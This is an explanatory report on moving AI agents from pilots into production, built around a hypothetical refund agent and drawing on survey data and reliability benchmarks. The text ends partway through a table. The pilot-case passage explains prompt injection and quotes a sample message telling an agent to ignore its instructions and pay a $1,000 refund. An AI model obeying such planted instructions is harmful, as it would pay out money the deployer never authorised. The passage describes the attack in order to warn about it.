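# Scaling Agentic AI from Pilot to Production: Why It Is Harder than Piloting, and Which Foundations Decide Success

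## What changes when an agent leaves a pilot and enters live work?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to choose and carry out steps towards a goal with software tools. A language model on its own can only write, but with access to an order database, a payment system and an email account, it can settle a customer's complaint from beginning to end. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code, prepare insurance approvals and diagnose equipment faults. An agent's deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, as distinct from the firm that built the model or the product.

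Deployers normally begin with a pilot, a limited trial with chosen cases, few connected systems and close human attention. Production is continuing use on real cases, where the agent's actions take effect and others depend on them. Scaling means extending production use to more cases, systems, teams or kinds of decision. These definitions vary. For example, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews and surveys of people who build agents, counts pilots as deployed systems alongside those in full production.

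A good pilot result reflects both the agent and the conditions of the trial. Many of those conditions disappear when live work begins, so the result is not a reliable forecast for production.

### How an agent works

There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says so and lists common features instead: some independent planning, and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The framework dates from January 2026, and an update on 20 May added practices and case studies, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards body NIST, describes an agent by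 its components, which are at least one generative model and software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" is important because it means the model has some choice over what happens next.

An agent works in a loop, with no sequence of steps written beforehand. It reads the situation, chooses a step, calls a tool, reads the result and continues from there. A tool call is one request from an agent to another system, such as reading a record or issuing a payment. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that one of two lamps arrived broken. The agent reads the message and requests the order record. The record shows that the lamps went out in separate parcels, so the agent makes a second tool call to find the delivery dates before working out what the shop owes. If the record had shown only one lamp, the agent might have asked the customer a question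 instead.

Each result gives the model new facts to work from, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* treats this feedback as crucial to judging progress. It also warns that errors can compound. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order may then correctly calculate a refund for the wrong purchase. The loop stops when the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit its builders set. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the usual conditions for ending the loop.

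A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but a person must act on its output. If a chatbot recommends a refund for the wrong lamp, a clerk can notice the mistake before any money is paid. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agentic AI, which takes the action itself. NIST likewise limits its inquiry to agents that can cause "persistent changes" outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

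Fixed automation acts by following steps that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, a rule could refund every unopened item returned within a month. Such rules handle exceptions and messages in ordinary language badly, and OpenAI lists refund approval among the decisions better suited to an agent. But because an agent is more flexible, nobody can list beforehand everything it will do. Many working systems fall between the two. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed built an insurance agent that always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, with freedom only within each step.

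Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in. A deployer can keep the same model when moving from pilot to production but change the other three parts, so that the live system differs from the one tested in the pilot.

### The refund agent

In this hypothetical example, a retailer pilots an agent to handle refund requests. Over six weeks, the agent works through 300 cases that staff have chosen. It reads one order database and drafts refunds, and a clerk approves each one before any money moves. The agent gets 270 cases right, and the clerk corrects the other 30. None of the 30 contains a serious error, defined here as paying the wrong person.

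The retailer is pleased and puts the agent into production. The agent now receives 10,000 cases a week. It can write to the payment system and customer records, and it sends email and runs at night.

| What changes | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Cases that staff chose | Whatever customers send |
| Volume | 300 in six weeks | 10,000 a week |
| Connected systems | One order database, read only | Orders, payments, customer records, email |
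| Attention per case | A clerk approves every draft | Too many cases for the same scrutiny |
| Permanence of effects | A draft that the clerk can change | Payments, altered records, sent emails |
| People affected | Mainly the clerk and the project team | Customers, finance staff, other teams |
| Working time | Six weeks, with staff watching | Day and night, with no end date |

Official and industry guidance disagree on whether a refund agent should have such powers. OpenAI treats refunds as a natural use, with human oversight of large ones until the deployer is confident in the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask first whether they could simplify or drop the process instead. Drafting refunds for a clerk fits that advice fairly well, but paying them out and editing customer records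 hardly does.

### What the pilot had been supplying

Staff who choose cases for a trial tend to pick clear ones because they need to know the right answer to mark the agent's work. This keeps difficult cases away from the agent. Live customers pay partly with gift cards, send back the wrong item, or write on behalf of a parent whose account is in another name, and a few lie. Some may try prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that it follows someone else's instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding which agent outputs can go through without human review, treats a test result as holding for the version tested and the population of work in the evaluation, with no guarantee once the mix of work or the environment changes. The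 retailer's result of 270 out of 300 came from cases its own staff picked, so it may not hold for live customers.

Higher volume would matter even if the mix of cases stayed the same. The pilot averaged 50 cases a week, and a clerk could correct the five that the agent got wrong alongside other work. Production brings 10,000 cases a week, so at the same error rate the agent would get 1,000 wrong. Finding no serious errors in 300 pilot cases is also weak evidence that none will occur in 10,000. If the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy, the pilot might produce two or three examples, each of which the clerk fixes by hand. In production, the same misreading could affect hundreds of customers before anyone notices the pattern.

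The pilot's single order database also helped, because somebody had probably checked that its records were complete and explained its odd field names to the developers. With four systems, records can conflict. The customer record may hold a new address while the order holds the old one, and the payment system may list an expired card. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI stalls between pilot and production*, by an analyst whose firm has business ties to technology vendors, contrasts the curated datasets and motivated team of the experimental phase with live data, thousands of users and regulatory review. Preparing the data and systems can take far longer than building the agent. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Tottenham Hotspur, a football club, spent roughly two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched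 a support agent for fans. Lorica cautions that most published accounts of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

Connecting an agent to other systems also creates technical problems. Several teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues limited what their agents could do or where they used them because the agents were hard to fit into older systems with existing security and compliance rules. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that each added component also gives an attacker another way in. An agent that only reads from one database is therefore less exposed than one connected to many systems.

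Customers saw no uncorrected errors in the pilot because the clerk caught all 30. The agent alone was right in nine cases out of ten, but the retailer may have the perfect record it achieved with the clerk in mind when it approves the launch. Giving every live case the same attention would take 200 times the clerk's hours, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It sets out a range of arrangements, from an agent that proposes while a person approves every step to one that acts while a person only observes, perhaps auditing the work afterwards. The pilot was at the cautious end, and volume pushes production towards the other. The retailer also cannot assume that a clerk who did well with 50 drafts a week would do equally well with thousands. *READY or Not* treats the success rate of human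 review as an assumption unless someone has tested the review itself.

The clerk's approval also put a delay between the agent's choice and any effect on the world. A wrong draft takes a few minutes to fix. A wrong payment may be recovered if the recipient cooperates, but nobody can unsend an email that gives one customer's address to another. A wrongly altered record can be worse than either, since other systems may copy the mistake before anyone finds it. According to IMDA, how much harm an agent can do depends partly on whether it can change data and how easily its actions can be reversed. Some teams deliberately keep the delay. For example, one agent that Pan and colleagues describe investigates faults in live software and writes reports for engineers, but changes nothing itself. Other teams let an agent make changes only in a sealed-off test environment, where rule-based checks run before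 any change reaches the live system.

In the pilot, the clerk knew that the agent was on trial and expected mistakes. In live work, a customer may not know that an agent handled the request, may not spot an underpayment, and may have no obvious person to ask. This is one reason teams often release agents first to their own employees. Pan and colleagues found that errors do less harm in internal use and help is close at hand. Other parts of the business also come to depend on the agent's output. Finance staff reconcile accounts against the refunds, and the retailer's buyers judge a product partly by how often customers return it. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that passes from one agent to others, which then order too much or too little. A refund agent that records the wrong reason for a return could similarly mislead the buyers.

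Finally, a live agent has to keep working after conditions change and its developers move on to other work. During the six-week pilot, the returns policy, product range and model probably stayed much the same, and the developers watched closely because the trial was their project. Afterwards, the retailer rewrites its policy, enters the Christmas season and replaces its order system. The model's supplier will also release a new version. Pan and colleagues report that upgrades can break working agents, and that one team kept older models running beside the new ones for this reason. Night work is a more immediate problem. If 10,000 cases are spread evenly over the week, about one arrives every minute, so a fault that begins at midnight and goes unnoticed until six in the morning would affect more than 350 cases, which is more than the whole pilot handled.

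### The six foundations

The retailer cannot carry the pilot's supports into production as they were, so it has to replace them with arrangements that hold up without a clerk on every case. Such an arrangement is a foundation: an organisational or technical arrangement that must work before an agent can safely act with less supervision. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, makes a related distinction between capability, meaning what an agent can do under test, and readiness, which also depends on such things as ownership, monitoring, approval and a way to undo actions. His company makes a tool for assessing readiness, so he has an interest in the distinction, but the refund agent bears it out. Six foundations follow from the changes above:

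- Because errors now reach customers and other teams, a named person must own the agent's actions and have the power to change or stop it.
- Connections to payments, records and email make it necessary to limit which systems the agent can reach, and to settle on whose authority it does so.
- With nobody choosing the cases or tidying the records, the agent needs data that is accurate, current and lawful for it to use.
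- Since no clerk can give 10,000 cases a week the care that 50 received, the retailer needs a rule for which decisions a person will review.
- Actions that take effect at once, at any hour, call for ways to contain a failure by halting the agent early and reversing what it has done.
- As policies, customers and models change, the retailer must keep testing and monitoring the agent for as long as it runs, so that trust in it continues to rest on evidence.

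## How many pilots reach production, and what do the successful ones share?

There is no reliable figure for the share of agent pilots that reach production. To get one, researchers would have to track a set of pilots from start to finish. In the large surveys, managers instead report how far their organisation has got at a single point in time. Their answers suggest that a minority of organisations now run agents at some scale, that this minority is growing mainly among large organisations, and that most organisations cannot yet point to any effect of AI on their earnings.

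### What the surveys count

The most recent large survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,719 people in 97 countries who responded between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

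An organisation counts as "scaling" here if it is scaling agents in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing. No more than 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. About two in ten said their organisation had reached the scaling phase with agents across the whole enterprise.

Some large organisations seem to have moved on from trials. The share experimenting with or piloting agents fell from 43 to 33 percent in a year, while the share with no agents also fell, from 30 to 27 percent. But only 552 people answered in both years, so the comparison is mostly between different respondents and does not track individual pilots.

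Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, conducted in August and September 2025. Of the respondents, 23 percent said their organisation used agents at least moderately. The survey also asked what share of the organisation's AI experiments had gone into production, which is closer to measuring how pilots fare, although the question covered all AI, not only agents. Only a quarter of respondents put the share at 40 percent or more, so the other three-quarters estimated that most of their organisation's experiments had not reached production.

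Fifty-four percent of Deloitte's respondents expected to reach the 40 percent mark within three to six months, a period that ended in early 2026. But managers' expectations about AI have a poor record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, and in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had.

Surveys by companies that sell agent technology give much higher figures. CrewAI's *The state of agentic AI in 2026* (2026) surveyed 500 senior leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees. It reports that 65 percent of the companies were using agents and that 81 percent had "fully adopted" them or were "actively scaling" them. The second number is oddly larger, since a company cannot scale agents that it does not use. The two questions may have had different wording or respondents, but CrewAI's summary does not explain the gap. Digital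 Commerce 360, a trade publication, describes the 81 percent as companies where adoption is fully scaled or expanding across teams, which could include a company going from one team to two.

CrewAI sells software for building and managing agents. Every respondent to its survey planned to expand their use of agents, and none reported zero benefit, so the sample probably includes few companies whose pilots failed.

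A Gartner survey on AI in general found that 22 percent of organisations had scaled it across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach. *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully* (Kitson, 2026) gives the sample as 1,303 respondents. A second vendor figure comes from Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders and reports that 57 percent of organisations deploy agents for multi-stage work.

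| Survey | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, all respondents | Scaling agents across the organisation | About 20% |
| Deloitte | At least moderate use of agents | 23% |
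| Deloitte | 40% or more of AI experiments in production | 25% |
| Gartner | AI of any kind scaled across several business units, or an AI-first approach | 22% |
| Anthropic | Agents deployed for multi-stage work | 57% |
| CrewAI | Using agents | 65% |
| CrewAI | Agents fully adopted or actively scaling | 81% |

The retailer with the refund agent could meet or miss most of these thresholds. It was already "using" an agent during its six-week pilot. After launch, it had an agent in production and could fairly claim to be scaling in one function, but it would still answer no if asked about scaling across the organisation. A manager asked about "moderate" use would have to guess what the word meant.

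### Earnings and running costs

Wider use of AI has not yet led more respondents to report a financial return. In the McKinsey survey, 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. This gap may exist because saved time raises profit only if the company uses it to do more work or spend less. Many deployments may also be too recent to appear in annual results.

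Other surveys measure success differently. In Anthropic's survey, 80 percent of organisations said their agents already brought measurable economic returns, but a few hours saved in one team would meet that standard. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of organisations have met their productivity and savings goals for AI, a figure that depends on how ambitious those goals were.

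Running costs are also a constraint. About one in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said that their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of operating costs, and about one in ten said it was limiting its use of agents for that reason. These costs include model use, which suppliers charge for by the token, a small piece of text. Michael Chui, a co-author of the survey, says the price of a token has fallen but the number used has risen faster. Agents add to token use because each pass through the loop calls the model again, usually with the record of earlier steps attached.

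Running costs are easy to miss in a pilot because it handles few cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent uses 20 cents' worth of tokens per case. The pilot's 50 cases a week would cost $10, but 10,000 cases would cost $2,000 a week. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the work cost before. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues called running costs negligible compared with the pay of medical professionals and senior engineers. Refund clerks earn less, so the retailer can spend less on the agent before it stops saving money. Some of the interviewed teams cut costs by sending simple subtasks to smaller models, and one ran a high-volume job on its own hardware with an openly available model.

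Organisations that succeed with AI can still run into cost limits. In the McKinsey survey, those reporting the largest gains from AI are about three times as likely as others to say that costs restrict their use of coding agents. They are also twice as likely to be scaling such agents.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA initiative. Technology shares fell that month. According to a column in Fortune (2025), investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the research had found.

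The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) offers the best-developed criticism of the famous 95 percent failure rate. He says the report found that 60 percent of organisations had looked into custom AI tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had successfully put one into production. The 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded.

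The sample was also smaller than most readers believed. The Fortune (2025) article that spread the claim reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report itself. The 5 percent figure appears to be based on the interviews alone, so it would represent two or three organisations.

Wiblin's corrected figure has the same weakness. If a fifth of the 52 organisations ran pilots, then the quarter that succeeded is only two or three out of about ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The correction shows that the headline was wrong, but the sample is too small to provide a reliable estimate in its place.

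Accounts of what the report counted as success differ too. Fortune wrote of pilots that achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". Wiblin describes the test as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and notes that a project that broke even would fail. Goedecke, on his own website, quotes a definition that counts a tool as successful if users or executives have remarked on such an effect, so the test was strict but also subjective. The trade outlet BigDATAwire complains that the report barely explains how it arrived at the number.

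Goedecke cites studies from before generative AI that found failure rates of 61 or 84 percent for ordinary IT projects and 98 percent for large, complex ones. So even if most AI pilots fail, that would not show that AI is unusually hard to adopt.

### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

The other famous figure of 2025 came from Gartner (2025), which predicted in June that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Some writers have since treated this prediction as a finding. Pan and colleagues, for example, cite a news story about it among "studies" showing that agent deployments often fail.

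Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it reached the figure. It mentioned a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19 percent said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42 percent said it had invested conservatively, but a cancellation rate cannot be derived from these answers about spending. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma argued that hype was driving most projects and that the models of mid-2025 were too immature to pursue complex business goals on their own. Companies have since replaced those models with much stronger ones.

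Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors sell chatbots and older automation as agents. It estimated that of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents, only about 130 really did. If so, some of the cancelled projects will never have involved an agent.

The forecast has more than a year left to run, and Gartner was still presenting it in August 2026, at an event in Japan covered by DIGITAL X (2026). The evidence so far is mixed. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That figure counts firms rather than projects, so a firm that dropped one project out of twenty counts as much as one that dropped them all. The rise in scaling at large organisations is evidence against the forecast but does not refute it, because a company can expand its best agents while cancelling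 many others.

Counts of actual projects are rare. Lorica cites one from Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, which found that 88 percent of its own AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. The figure covers only one company and comes from an Amazon Web Services blog post introducing a platform built on Amazon's technology.

None of these figures separates good ideas that stalled from bad ideas that companies stopped in time. Companies run pilots partly to find out whether to continue. If the retailer had learned in six weeks that a simple rule could settle most refund requests, it could have written the rule and cancelled the agent. The pilot would have paid for itself, but a survey would still have recorded a cancelled project. A post on arnon.dk, written by an employee of a software vendor, makes a similar complaint that the NANDA report would count a two-week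 technical experiment as a failure once it ended.

Deloitte describes a pattern of stopping that does waste money. Companies see good results under controlled conditions, cannot tell which projects will pay off in live use, and fund another cheap pilot because scaling the last one would be harder. Work that a team expected to take three months can take 18 once it has to connect to existing systems. A healthcare executive told Deloitte that teams often cannot say how they would scale a pilot if it worked. The opposite mistake, launching a weak agent, is harder to see in the surveys because they count it as a success.

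### What working agents had in common in 2025

The most detailed evidence on agents in live use comes from Pan and colleagues. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots serving real users. They also ran an online survey of people who build agents, received 306 responses, and kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional, so many findings rest on fewer than 86 answers.

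Most of the agents had limited autonomy. Among the 60 systems whose builders reported the number of steps, 68 percent ran at most 10 before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the team had also set the order of the main tasks in advance. Reliability was the teams' biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it largely by restricting what the agents could do. They accepted less capable agents to gain more control over how the agents behaved.

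Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, without further training, and guided them with written instructions. Training a model further takes considerable effort, and a team may have to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model. Competitors could buy the same models, so a team's choice of model probably explains little of its success.

Builders of 31 systems described how they checked results, and 74 percent relied on experts, operators or users. About half used a second model as a judge, often alongside human review. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with known answers. In some kinds of work, it also takes a long time to learn whether an answer was right. For instance, an AI agent's mistake on an insurance task may be noticed only when a patient's approval is delayed or the insurer loses money.

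Employees were the main users of 52 percent of the surveyed systems and customers were the main users of 40 percent, which fits the habit of releasing agents internally first. Even agents for outside users generally assisted an expert who checked the output. In 66 percent of systems, the agent could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to review the response. The refund agent, which paid customers directly and handled one case a minute, would have been unusual among these systems.

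These findings have several limitations. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and events on agents, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Three-quarters of those teams worked at large or well-established organisations. Nobody audited the systems. The authors advise against reading the percentages as lasting estimates of how common each practice is. The limit of 10 steps may already be out of date because models have improved so much since 2025.

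The study's greatest limitation in explaining what makes agents succeed is that it has no group of failed pilots for comparison. If failed pilots had also stopped after 10 steps, the limit would not explain why the others succeeded. The full set of survey responses does include prototypes and research systems, which tended to run for more steps and rely somewhat less on human evaluation, but prototypes are not failed pilots. Teams may also add such limits because they have decided to launch, which would make the limits a result of going into production rather than a cause.

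Lorica's more recent examples, from November 2026, suggest that, of these habits, limiting what an agent may do is outlasting prescribing how it works. Duke Energy's agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but its engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, between 70 and 80 specialised agents work in a chain on credit memos, and staff remain responsible for the final analysis. However, an engineer at the ride-hailing company Lyft told Lorica that heavily scripted agents cannot cope with situations their developers did not foresee. Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud to people but lets the agent work out the steps in other cases.

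Lorica also finds companies building shared platforms so that each new agent does not need its own access controls, monitoring and tests. This could plausibly make later agents easier to launch than the first. But Lorica, like Pan and colleagues, is describing successful projects.

### Does redesigning the work explain success?

McKinsey instead points to changes in the work around the agent. It classes 6 percent of its respondents as AI "high performers", meaning that they attribute at least 5 percent of their organisation's earnings to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

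Organisations that redesigned their workflows were much more likely to be high performers, but most of them still were not. The survey covered 92 high performers and 1,429 others. Roughly 68 of the high performers had redesigned their workflows, as had about 357 of the rest. That makes about one in six of the organisations that redesigned their workflows high performers, compared with about one in 45 of those that did not. These counts ignore the survey's weighting by country, but they give a fair idea of the proportions.

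The survey also does not show that redesign caused the gains. High performers are twice as likely to say that senior leaders are committed to AI, and more than twice as likely to devote over 15 percent of their technology budget to it. A well-run company with money to spend might do well even without new workflows. Early gains could also have persuaded managers to reorganise more of the business. Finally, the same person reported both the redesign and the earnings, and an executive who led a reorganisation has reason to credit it with the results.

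The advice also tends to match what the adviser sells. McKinsey and Deloitte both recommend redesigning work, and companies pay them to help do it. CrewAI concludes that companies need a secure platform for agents, and Anthropic concludes that they need purpose-built infrastructure, including Anthropic's own tools. Wiblin makes the same criticism of the NANDA report, whose authors were all developing or selling the type of agent framework it recommends. The advice may still be right, but agreement among these firms is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain. The study by Pan and colleagues is less affected by such interests because it comes mainly from universities, although some of its authors work for IBM, and technology companies including Amazon and Google helped fund it.

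A fair test would randomly assign similar teams to keep their old process or redesign it, then compare error rates, costs and earnings. Until someone runs such a test, redesign remains a serious alternative to the view that foundations such as ownership, access limits and review decide the outcome. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because high performers are also more likely than others to have decided when a person must check an AI's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

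The refund process shows why they overlap. The retailer could keep the process as it is and have the agent imitate the clerk. Or it could use a fixed rule to refund parcels that the carrier has recorded as lost, give the agent the requests that require interpreting a message, and send suspected fraud straight to staff. The second option redesigns the workflow. It also leaves the agent with fewer cases and less reason to use the payment system, and it requires the retailer to decide which refunds a person will review.

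## Why can an agent that did well in a pilot fail in daily use?

In the retailer's pilot, the agent handled 300 cases without a serious error, defined as drafting a payment to the wrong person. An agent that makes this error in 1 case out of 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without one (0.99^300). The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious errors is therefore about 1 percent. A common shortcut estimates this bound as roughly 3/n after n cases without an error, which here is 3/300.

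At 10,000 cases a week, a rate of 1 percent means 100 payments a week to the wrong person. Because 1 percent is an upper bound, the true number may be five or zero, but the pilot cannot rule out 100. If the retailer would accept at most one such payment a week, it needs a bound of 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean cases. Production handles that many in three weeks, while the pilot, at 50 cases a week, would have needed more than 11 years.

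The estimate for ordinary errors is more reliable because the pilot had 30 of them. Thirty errors in 300 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 7 to 14 percent, or 700 to 1,400 errors a week in production.

Both calculations assume that the pilot cases resemble live ones, as a random sample would. The retailer's staff chose the cases, so the assumption fails. Suppose that requests involving gift cards or another person's account make up a tenth of live work, that the agent pays the wrong person in 20 percent of them, and that staff left them out of the pilot. The agent would then make 200 serious errors a week in live use, twice the upper bound, even though the pilot showed none. A longer pilot would miss these errors too if the cases were chosen in the same way. The pilot also gives no evidence about mistakes the agent had no means of making, such as sending an email to the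 wrong address, because it could not send email.

The retailer could get better evidence by having the agent draft answers to a random sample of live requests while clerks keep handling them. After 3,000 drafts without a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.1 percent, or 10 errors a week, as long as the mix of requests stayed the same.

### How errors add up over a long task

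A live refund takes more steps than a draft did in the pilot. If a refund takes 20 steps, and each succeeds 99 percent of the time independently of the others, the agent would complete only 82 percent of refunds (0.99^20). With five steps, it would complete 95 percent. To complete 99 percent of 20-step refunds, it could fail at only about one step in 2,000.

This is too pessimistic when the agent can recover from its mistakes. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for the brand, got no results, reasoned that this was unexpected and searched by product name instead.

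If the refund agent corrected half of its slips in this way, 90 percent of 20-step cases would succeed. If it corrected nine in ten, 98 percent would. But the agent has to notice a slip while it can still fix it. It can easily spot an empty search result and repeat the search, but a payment to the wrong customer may produce the same confirmation message as a payment to the right one.

Failures are often not independent, either. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, accepted the empty result and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. All three errors came from how the database spelled the brand name, and the same error could have recurred whenever a customer typed the name with a space.

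In tests by Ritchie and colleagues, weaker models often misused tools or planned badly, while stronger ones tended to miss what a person would have inferred. One customer asked about a new graphics card and, to help the shop find the account, added that the name on it "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. A refund agent with write access to customer records could misread a message in the same way and save the wrong change. The best model in the test, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 percent of the tasks in December 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so that figure is out of date, but agents still encounter misleading records and ambiguous messages.

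Within a single case, shared causes can make the 82 percent figure too low. At the extreme, if one misunderstanding ruins all 20 steps in 1 percent of cases and no other errors occur, 99 percent of cases succeed. Across many cases, however, shared causes make errors arrive together. An average of 10 wrong payments a week could mean 10 every week, or none for months and then several hundred in a weekend. Shared causes also weaken the evidence from the pilot. If 40 of the 300 cases were near-identical claims for broken lamps, they tested the agent on much the same problem 40 times.

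### Accuracy and consistency

The agent handled each pilot case only once, so the retailer knows it was 90 percent accurate but not whether it would handle the same case the same way again. Models usually choose words with some randomness, and even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can change the output. This matters to customers because many send nearly the same request. If eight people each receive two lamps, one of them broken, all eight should get the same refund.

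The measure pass^k captures this as the chance that k repeated runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks in a test. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, which is useful only if someone can pick out a successful run before it takes effect.

Two agents can both be right 90 percent of the time but differ in consistency. An erratic agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine-tenths of tasks and always fails on the rest. If a task is run eight times, the chance that all eight runs succeed is 43 percent (0.9^8) for the erratic agent and 90 percent for the steady one. A pilot that runs each of 300 cases once would score both agents at about 270.

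The steady agent is easier to manage because staff can look for what its failures have in common. If it fails whenever a customer paid partly with a gift card, the retailer can keep those cases away from it. But until someone notices the pattern, all of those customers get the wrong answer. The erratic agent's mistakes are harder to predict, but the retailer can catch many of them by comparing repeated drafts. If the agent drafted each refund three times and the retailer used the majority answer, that answer would be right in 97 percent of cases. This wouldn't help the steady agent, which would repeat the same mistake in every draft, and with either agent the drafts have to be compared before the payment is made.

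Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a formula that separates consistency from accuracy. It starts with several runs of each of T tasks. If p is the share of successful runs on a given task, then:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × the sum of (2p − 1)² over all T tasks

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The erratic agent has p = 0.9 on every task, so each task adds 0.8², and its score, the average, is 0.64. The steady agent has p = 1 on most tasks and p = 0 on the rest, so each task adds either 1² or (−1)², and its score is 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

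These are long-run values. With only five runs per task, as Rabanser and colleagues used, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because a few lucky or unlucky runs can make its results on a task look more consistent than they are. An earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so the 2026 conference version is the one to reuse.

The retailer could find out which kind of agent it has by running the pilot cases again. Eight runs of all 300 cases would cost $480 at the illustrative price of 20 cents per case, and the agent would not transfer any money because it would only write drafts.

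### How consistent are current models?

Several tests from the second half of 2026 ran the same tasks repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses simulated business workflows where an agent's actions change stored records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of single runs, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 47.5 percent of tasks. The second figure would have been close to zero if the agent had had the same chance of success on every task, and 66.5 percent if it had always got the same result when repeating a task. Claude Opus 5 always succeeded on 241 tasks, always failed on 106, and had mixed results on the rest.

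Two models with equal accuracy can differ in consistency. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial audit work, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on 44 percent of single runs. Over eight runs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time on 18 percent of tasks, and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 13 percent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 76 percent of tasks, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could do more of the work but less dependably.

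GPT-6 Astra was the more consistent of the two leading models on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding in unfamiliar software. It earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Consistency therefore seems to depend on the work as well as the model, so a deployer cannot safely assume that a ranking from someone else's test will hold for its own work.

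The total can also stay the same while individual results change. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test that uses software for keeping customer records, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different outcome the second time. Since the totals matched, presumably 15 went from success to failure and 15 from failure to success. If the retailer compared only its weekly totals, it would miss that some customers had started getting wrong answers.

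The table includes results from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures the reliability of language models and uses four runs.

| Test | Model | Success on a single run | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
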